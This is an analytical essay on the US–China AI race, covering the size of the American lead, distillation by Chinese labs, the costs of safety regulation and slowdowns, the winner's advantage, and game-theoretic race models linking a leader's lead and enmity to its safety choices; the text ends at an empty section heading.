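A lead in months says little about how much better the leader's models are unless one also knows how fast AI is improving. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a seven-month lead is nearly two doublings:

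2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8

The leader's models could then handle tasks almost four times as long as its rival's models could. If the best American model can handle tasks that take a person 27 hours, the best Chinese model would handle tasks that take about seven. With a four-month lead, the leader's models could handle tasks about 2.2 times as long, and with a nine-month lead, about 5.7 times as long.

This calculation assumes that time horizons doubled at the same rate throughout the seven months, and that Chinese models lag as far behind on METR's tasks as on Epoch's index. Both assumptions are shaky. Epoch's average covers years when AI was improving more slowly. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, cite an earlier METR estimate that time horizons doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a seven-month lead meant time horizons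 only twice as long. They also note that Epoch's own benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. The two organisations may be measuring different things, in which case a lag from one cannot simply be combined with a growth rate from the other.

If METR is right that AI progress has accelerated, each month of lead now represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. Chinese companies must also be speeding up, or their lag would have grown.

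### How a follower drafts

A follower is drafting when it uses the leader's outputs, published ideas, data or secrets to advance faster than it could alone. The word comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind.

The best-documented form is distillation, in which the follower sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and any reasoning displayed. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had counted over 16 million such exchanges through more than 24,000 accounts. About 13 million came from one Chinese company, MiniMax. In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges, made within three months, to Alibaba. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, adds that distilled data reduces the demand on a company's own scarce chips.

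Distillation helps mainly with post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks. It helps less with pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computing power. But post-training has become much more important. Qian quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent in late 2026.

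A distilled model is usually worse than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Companies also need to let a model learn from its own trial and error, which they cannot do by copying another model's answers.

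Followers also learn from published research and from seeing that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power. But American companies can also read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, so *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying ideas probably does little to close the gap.

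Waiting also makes training data cheaper. Leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell these more widely a few months later, for far less. A company willing to stay slightly behind can spend the savings elsewhere.

Researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs, but few are moving to China. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. Espionage could matter far more. If spies stole the leader's model weights, the follower could catch up in a day, although it would still need chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it.

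Buying or renting American chips also helps China keep up. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to about 300 rented servers over the internet could have taken months.

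### How large the lead would be without drafting

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps China. ChinaTalk describes the calculation:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
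3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments suggests that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch observed. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of computing power adds about 3.25 months of lead. Distillation therefore helps Chinese companies as much as two doublings would, or four times as many chips.

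The weakest step is converting computing power into months of lead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth 14 to 29 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected a lead of only three to six months from five times the computing power, because each country divides its chips among many companies and uses. Progress at the frontier depends on how many chips a single project can use, and a national total may be a poor measure of that.

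The sources agree more about distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that it can make up for a severalfold shortage of chips but not a tenfold one, which fits IFP's factor of four. The evidence is thin, though, and the savings vary enormously between benchmarks. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth a little more than 6.5 months, since it includes more than distillation. Anthropic, which competes with the companies these measures would hurt, has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in the chip controls.

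The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites the steadiness of China's lag as a sign of distillation. If each Chinese model were a copy of a recent American one, it would always arrive a few months later. Epoch's essay has a different explanation, though both could be true. The ratio of computing power between the two countries may not have changed much, and a steady ratio would also produce a steady lag.

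The coming year may help show how important distillation has been to Chinese companies, because American companies are blocking it just as the US government restricts chip rental. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the limits on distillation would affect updates to existing models first, while the loss of rented chips would affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. If minor updates suddenly become much less impressive while Chinese companies can still rent chips, distillation was probably important.

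### The cost of ordinary safety rules

Governments could impose many safety rules without giving up much of the lead. Alexander argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that the main American proposals would cost too little to decide the race. Bills in California and New York would make the largest companies publish safety policies, test their models for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. He put the cost of testing at about $25 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of the $25–75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 per cent of training costs. Outside audits and technology to track chips' location might add another 1 per cent.

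On these figures, a tenfold advantage in computing power would fall to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage gives the United States a lead of one to two years, the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

This is a good answer to the claim that any safety regulation would hand the race to China. But it holds only if the rules are cheap to follow and companies can do most of the work without stopping development. A rule that halted training for three months would shorten the lead by about three months, even if the paperwork cost nothing. Alexander also thinks rules on how schools, hospitals and businesses use AI could do more damage, because China's best chance of winning is in applications. The deliberate slowdowns that Amodei and others proposed in 2026 go well beyond the bills Alexander considered.

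### Two ways to slow down

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. This assumes that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed. ChinaTalk disputes that assumption, arguing that if Chinese progress depends partly on new American models, slower American progress will also slow China. It considers two policies: limits on what companies can put into AI development, and longer delays before they release new models.

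Limits on inputs could cap the computing power companies use or restrict how far they automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects such limits to eliminate a significant part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability requires multiplying computing power. A company that gives up half its chips loses only one doubling of computing power. The table applies IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling to cuts of different sizes, with Chinese computing power held constant.

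| Share of computing power the US keeps | US advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | about 5 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | none |

The last two columns agree today but diverge as the lead shrinks. A follower has less to learn from a model only slightly better than its own, so distillation should recover less time as the follower gets closer. This makes the column in which distillation recovers half more plausible. Even so, a cut to a quarter would leave a lead of about three months, which is well within the uncertainty of the calculation.

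How limits on automated research would affect the lead is harder to estimate. A company with more chips can run more automated researchers, so automation may widen the American lead in the coming years, and a limit would reduce that gain. But Fist and colleagues, who also work at IFP, point out that automated research under a deliberate limit might still improve AI much faster than it improves today.

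ChinaTalk is more optimistic about delayed releases. Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 March. If Chinese companies take seven months from release to match it, they will do so on 1 October, nine months after the American company finished it. If the American company waited another six months, until 1 September, to release the model and Chinese companies still needed seven months from release, they would match it the following April. But IFP's figures imply that they could match it without distillation 13 months after the American company finished it, around 1 February.

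In this example, the delay extends the real lead from nine months to 13. But Chinese companies would match the model five months after its release instead of seven, so anyone who judged the race by release dates would think China was catching up. The real lead would probably grow by less than four months, because Chinese companies could keep learning from older American models. Every leading American company would also have to wait, because Chinese companies could distil the models of any that did not.

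Delaying a model's release gives testers more time before the public gets access, but it does not slow the growth of capabilities, because companies can still use the model internally and build the next one at full speed. American companies would lose sales while they waited, although ChinaTalk doubts that all of the lost customers would turn to Chinese models.

A complete American halt would threaten the lead much more than a slowdown would. Chinese companies could keep distilling the models already on the market, and might come close to the frontier within months. But copying cannot take them past it, so they would then have to rely on their own research and chips, and would advance more slowly than when they were following American companies.

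### Doubts about how much China depends on drafting

This would be less reassuring if Chinese companies could keep up on their own. Chan told a congressional committee that the companies have made real gains in efficiency and that distillation does not fully explain their progress. DeepSeek, for example, developed training methods that researchers elsewhere have adopted. Moonshot attributes the improvements in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation. The White House says Moonshot used data from American models, as well as banned chips in Thailand.

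Epoch's essay accepts that Chinese researchers are inventive but argues that there is little reason to expect them to find efficiencies faster than their American rivals. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and American companies have more of it, so they can run more experiments. They can also adopt whatever Chinese companies publish. This argument is strong as long as Chinese companies keep publishing.

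It is also unclear how long American companies can limit distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that harvest answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data reaching distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sellers also offer their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

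Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer has to be able to see what it does. A Chinese company can record those actions, run the resulting code to check it, and train its own model on whatever works, all without the hidden reasoning. Coding also seems to be where China has learned most from the leading models, and it matters a great deal for the race because AI that is good at coding can help build its successor.

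Defences that limit how much Chinese companies learn from American models would give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down. But delaying the release of those models would then do less to hold Chinese companies back. Theft of model weights would undermine both the defences and the delay, because a thief can take an unreleased model.

A longer lead may not persuade American officials to slow down. In Washington, several people told Qian that the United States should get further ahead first, so that it could slow down more comfortably. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

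## What arriving first is worth

How far ahead a country needs to be depends on what it expects to gain by developing AGI first. The winner's advantage is how much better it is for a country to develop AGI first than for a rival to do so, assuming neither causes a catastrophe. This depends partly on who the rival is. Even if AGI let one country dominate all the others, most Americans would mind less if Britain had it than if China did.

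### Three claims about the winner

People who describe the race as winner-takes-all may be making any of three claims:

- The first developer will earn the largest profits.
- Its country will gain a lasting military edge.
- Its country will be able to stop all others from following.

A company can dominate the market for AI without giving its country better weapons, and a country can have better weapons without being able to stop its rivals from developing them too. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Losing the race is permanent only if the winner can stop everyone else from catching up, because a country that earns less or has weaker weapons for a while can still recover.

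The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for "complete world domination." According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the case for racing usually relies on such an advantage. The paper lists four assumptions behind that case: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or soon will be.

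Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has talked as if the winner would take everything. "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over," he said in April 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reported that on 8 September he warned there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and indicated that America's large defence budget would not protect it. He concluded: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," a remark also quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

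None of these remarks explains how AI would make American forces useless, or how long a Chinese lead would have to be. Bessent spoke of China "pulling away", which suggests a growing lead rather than an arrival a few months earlier. The Straits Times notes that he also seemed to be answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes. By October he was criticising "alarmism" about AI and conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

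### From AGI to a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner gives a much fuller argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It has four steps:

1. AGI takes over AI research and speeds it up.
2. Faster research gives the leader superintelligence while the follower is still far behind.
3. Superintelligence invents new weapons or finds ways to disable the rival's forces.
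4. The leader uses this power to stop others from catching up.

**Faster research.** At this step the leader only has to start first, so even a lead of weeks would be enough. How much it gains depends on how fast research then goes. Automated researchers could improve AI software on existing chips, without waiting for new factories. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this a software intelligence explosion. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how many years' worth of progress, at recent rates, might follow once AI has fully automated AI research.

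| Progress from better software | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These are informed guesses, and they depend heavily on what the model assumes about a few uncertain quantities.

**Superintelligence.** The lead a state needs depends on how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If the transition takes four months, the follower is only one month past AGI when the leader reaches superintelligence. If it takes three years, the follower is 33 months past AGI and nearly as capable as the leader. In both cases, a follower that can take the same path reaches superintelligence three months later, so the leader has three months to do something that the follower cannot undo.

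**Weapons.** Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create a military gap like the one in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own people. A country with superintelligence could use better sensors to find submarines, sabotage missile launchers with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, so even nuclear weapons would not protect the follower.

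Most of this requires factories, so it takes years. But Aschenbrenner also thinks "mere months" might be enough if AI improves itself rapidly, because hacking and small drone swarms need much less manufacturing. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes the extreme case as a "splendid first cyber strike", in which AGI finds and exploits so many weaknesses that the enemy's cyber defences fail.

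Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else, as the United States did with nuclear non-proliferation. That precedent offers him limited support, because non-proliferation limited the number of nuclear states but did not stop the Soviet Union, China or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. A leader that wanted to do better would probably have to use or threaten force, and finish before the follower had a comparable system.

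### Whether a small lead can be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Progress may be continuous enough that a country with level-30 AI could dominate one with level-15 AI but not one with level-29 AI. The argument for racing seems to depend on there being some level at which an AI system gives its owner power over anyone one level below.

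A large lead would also be hard to keep, because the follower might steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five protects against the best-resourced states.

The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 within a lead of a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. This is a good reason not to race, but it reduces the chance of gaining the winner's advantage, not the size of that advantage, which is measured by comparing two outcomes in which the winner stays in control.

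They also express their argument in payoffs, which only rank the outcomes by a country's preference. Racing alone originally gives a country 4, mutual restraint gives each country 3, and being the only one not to race gives 0. Because a decisive advantage is doubtful, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, which makes it no better than mutual restraint.

However, they leave the loser's payoff at 0, even though they acknowledge elsewhere that losing would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage, because the loser could catch up. By that reasoning, the loser's payoff should rise too. If it rose above 1, the payoff each country gets when both race, a country would do better not to race even if its rival did. Their doubts about a decisive advantage may therefore support a stronger conclusion than they draw. But they do not regard those doubts as conclusive, and they allow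 that AI could improve the leader's security enough to prevent theft.

### Gains from spreading AI through the economy

Even if the leader keeps its models secret, it may gain less from inventing AGI than other countries gain from using it. Electricity transformed economies over decades, as firms redesigned factories and trained workers, and the country that made a particular invention first did not necessarily benefit most. If AGI is similar, a country that gets it second but uses it in more factories could end up richer and better armed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China, United States and AI Race*, a speaker asks whether the United States is pursuing the wrong goal. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the United States leads in software and large models, while China leads in physical AI such as robots.

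AGI might spread faster than electricity did, because it could do much of the engineering and planning that adoption requires. It might also change how economies grow. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a world in which AI and robots do all the work, so that a country can turn output into more workers and the extra workers into more output. A simple model of this is

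Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this model the growth rate is proportional to output, so large economies grow faster than small ones. Suppose one trading bloc starts with an output of 60 and grows by 10 per cent a year, and the rest of the world starts with 40. The formula then gives the rest a growth rate of 6.7 per cent. After nine years the bloc's output is 600 and the rest's is 100, so its share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. It has pulled away without firing a shot.

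The formula cannot hold forever because it eventually gives infinite output, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. But the argument requires only a period of accelerating growth. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so such a period could widen their lead over the rest of the world.

The main obstacle to keeping a lead is copying. American companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Forethought therefore expects much of the new technology, including robots that can build more robots, to end up outside the United States. To prevent this, a government would have to block profitable sales and keep its allies' cooperation for years. Even today's restrictions strain diplomatic relations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin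 Wang Graylin*, Graylin complains that the belief in a world-ruling AI leads the United States to overprotect its models and makes it an unfriendly partner.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* has the best answer to the problem of copying. Once AI systems do all the research, no human employees will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. This could protect the methods used to build AI, but not the robots and chips that companies sell, which a buyer can take apart. The commenter thinks that a head start of years would definitely let even a small country outgrow everyone else, and that months might, unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade.

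### Why nuclear forces and factories still matter

A state with a better AI model would still face its rivals' missiles. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy by comparison, but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to force North Korea to give up its own.

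To escape nuclear retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at almost the same time, or build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming attack would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together in an operation nobody could rehearse. The rival could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if the leading state had a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle bombs into its cities. The leading state could not be certain of losing no cities, even with a superintelligent adviser.

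Manufacturing capacity also limits how quickly a new idea can change a war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) points out that both sides in Ukraine keep finding defences against new drones, from jamming to simple netting. Armies using AGI would have to keep replacing lost equipment, so their supplies would limit how well they could fight. China leads in industrial robots and electricity, so it might produce more drones than the United States even if its AI were slightly worse. Aschenbrenner himself stresses China's ability to build, noting that in a decade it has added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

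Defenders of the decisive-advantage argument can reply that countermeasures take time. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, the follower might be unable to move its submarines or rebuild its networks in time. Superintelligence might also find methods nobody has thought of. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control the missiles. But he points out that if AGI can do anything, racing to build it makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

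Nuclear weapons are also less useful against gradual losses. A country might threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but it could hardly do so each time its rival won another export market or broke into another computer network. Fearon's argument therefore applies best to a sudden military victory and least to a leader that outgrows its rival over many years. To outgrow its rival, the leader needs a lasting lead and an effective way to stop the rival from copying it, and arriving a few months early doesn't provide either.

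### Making second place survivable

The winner's advantage partly depends on how badly the loser fares, so a country can reduce it by preparing to come second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a force can "ride out" an attack if it can survive the first strike and still retaliate. Once both superpowers had such forces, neither could expect to win by striking first.

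Under the AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare to quickly counter new weapons that a rival developed with AI. It would not try to win the race or limit the speed of AI progress. According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of AGI Rideout, the strategy would involve protecting and dispersing infrastructure, keeping spare capacity, and creating two new agencies. One would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad, and the other would develop responses.

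If this protection worked, Americans would have less to fear from a Chinese victory, and China would gain less from winning because it could not easily coerce the United States. China would still need similar protection of its own to feel safer about an American victory.

The strategy has practical problems. In his chapter for the RAND collection, Mueller acknowledges that a country pays for defences before it knows whether it will need them, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. China might also mistake American preparations for the start of an offensive. The reviewer mainly objects that rapidly self-improving AI could produce new threats faster than any agency could answer them. This is a serious problem for countermeasures that must keep up with each new weapon. It matters less for protections that already exist when the leader gets ahead. For example, a country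 can keep some of its missiles hidden even if its AI is worse than its rival's.

### The same three months at two speeds

Suppose the leader is three months ahead, which is less than most estimates of the current American lead over China. With slow progress, AI advances at its average pace from 2019 to early 2025, when METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months. With rapid self-improvement, AI advances nine times as fast, making three years' worth of progress in four months. Forethought considers that pace about 40 per cent likely once AI has automated AI research.

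| | Slow progress | Rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress between leader and follower | 3 months | 27 months |
| Length of tasks the leader's AI can do, compared with the follower's | 1.3 times | about 14 times |
| Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level | 3 months | 3 months |

If progress is slow, the leader can sell better products for three months and may keep some of the customers it wins. It does not have time to turn its lead into weapons before the follower has much the same AI. The first developer may well profit most, but its advantage is modest, and the follower does not suffer the total defeat that Bessent described.

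Rapid self-improvement makes the gap in capability much larger, but it does not give the leader any more time to manufacture weapons. Aschenbrenner estimates that a couple of years would bring complete dominance, but he means two years of having superintelligence, with time to develop and build weapons. Here the leader has 27 months' worth of extra AI progress and only three months in which to use it. It could attempt a huge cyberattack or sabotage the follower's AI projects, but it could not count on disarming a nuclear power. If it did nothing and progress later slowed, the gap would shrink back to three months' worth of ordinary progress.

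Scott Alexander considers almost exactly this case in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, with the United States three months ahead of China. He argues that the leader would have a strong incentive to use its advantage at once, perhaps to bring about bloodless regime change, and that China might consider attacking American data centres before that could happen. From 1945, the United States held a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years and chose not to use it against the Soviet Union. A government that made the same choice with a three-month lead in superintelligence would gain far less from arriving first.

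## How the size of a lead affects the leader's caution

How cautious a leader can be without being overtaken depends on how far behind its rival is and on how much that rival minds coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) combines these two quantities in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Several later models extend it.

### A race on capability minus safety

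In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is how fast it could work without precautions. Capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

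Complete safety therefore sets a team back by one unit of capability, and μ measures how widely capabilities vary compared with that loss. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by skimping slightly on safety, whereas if μ is 10, leads are usually so large that skimping seldom changes who wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the winner's advantage as a share of the difference in payoff between a safe win and a disaster.

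### Why the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's capability minus the second team's. The leader wins, but it can take only as many precautions as the second team's threat to overtake it allows:

1. The leader chooses a safety level s.
2. To match the leader's score, the second team must set its own safety Δ lower, at s − Δ.
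3. If it wins that way, its expected payoff is s − Δ.
4. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
5. It prefers to overtake if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The table shows what happens when the leader is 0.3 ahead.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's safety |
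|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 0.7 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the leader gives up twice its lead for safety and still wins, because the second team is taking precautions too. That team would rather lose to a fairly safe leader than win with an AI that will probably cause a disaster. It abandons all precautions only at an enmity of 1, and the leader can then give up no more than its lead.

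A lead in months can be roughly converted to the model's capability scale, which is not measured in time. If complete safety took 12 months, a seven-month lead would be equal to about 0.58, and at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster would be 42 per cent. If complete safety took 24 months, the chance would be 71 per cent. Nobody knows whether 12 or 24 months is closer to the truth, or whether any delay would be enough.

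A leader with a given lead is more cautious when enmity is lower. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the model to companies that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose enmity is 1 and the winner must donate half its prize to causes whose success the companies consider 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, enmity effectively falls to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from joining such a scheme, especially when the race is dangerous. Making the winner pay is difficult because it might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

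### When knowing more raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. This average depends on what the teams know when they choose their precautions.

When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en).

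A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, but weak teams take risks.

When every team knows everyone's capability, a leader whose lead Δ is smaller than e, the enmity between teams, chooses a safety level of Δ/e. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 − Δ/e, and it is zero for leads larger than e. The overall risk is the average of these risks over all possible leads.

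Writing k for en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | If capabilities vary little | If capabilities vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), if μ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

For two teams, the formulas give these results:

| Spread of capability (μ) | Enmity | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
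|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because such a team cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only make a certain victory more dangerous.

When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which means all the teams are weak. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ as capabilities spread out. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. Openness is therefore more dangerous than secrecy when capabilities vary widely, but it is safer when they vary little and enmity is moderate, as in the fourth row.

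The first column of results has little practical use now. In 2013 it was reasonable to say that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies in 2026 know much better what their own AI systems can do, so the realistic choice is between secrecy and openness, and the model provides no general answer to that choice.

Adding teams increases the danger if teams know everyone's capabilities or know none, not even their own. With μ and enmity both at 1 and all capabilities known, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 per cent. If teams know only their own capabilities and these vary widely, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

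### Adding luck

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. If m is 6, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.5 gives 95 per cent. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is Δ/e again.

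Luck generally makes states more careful, because cutting corners raises their chance of winning by less. Including luck also changes the earlier result about information. States that can see each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut precautions if they find they are close. The second effect can dominate in a highly decisive race, but in a less decisive one the first dominates and openness is safer than secrecy. In one example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at an m of 6. Secrecy may not help much even in a decisive race, since for those values the original formulas, which leave out luck, put the risk at 49 per cent with or without secrecy.

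Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik's public launch, by contrast, showed that the Soviet Union was ahead but within reach, and the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. Both secrecy and openness can evidently speed up a race, but these examples are hand-picked and do not measure how much safety either side gave up.

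It is hard to say how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for something that works. By that standard, a race to train a larger version of a current model is decisive, while a race to find a new method depends much more on luck.

Secrecy also makes caution harder to sustain when developers can react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that develop AI while safety knowledge improves. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms may settle into pacing, in which the leader gets some distance ahead, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The follower never pauses while it is behind. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but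 does not rule out an equilibrium in which both firms race. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A plausible reason is that a firm that cannot see its rival's progress may not know whether it can safely pause.

### Races with many rounds

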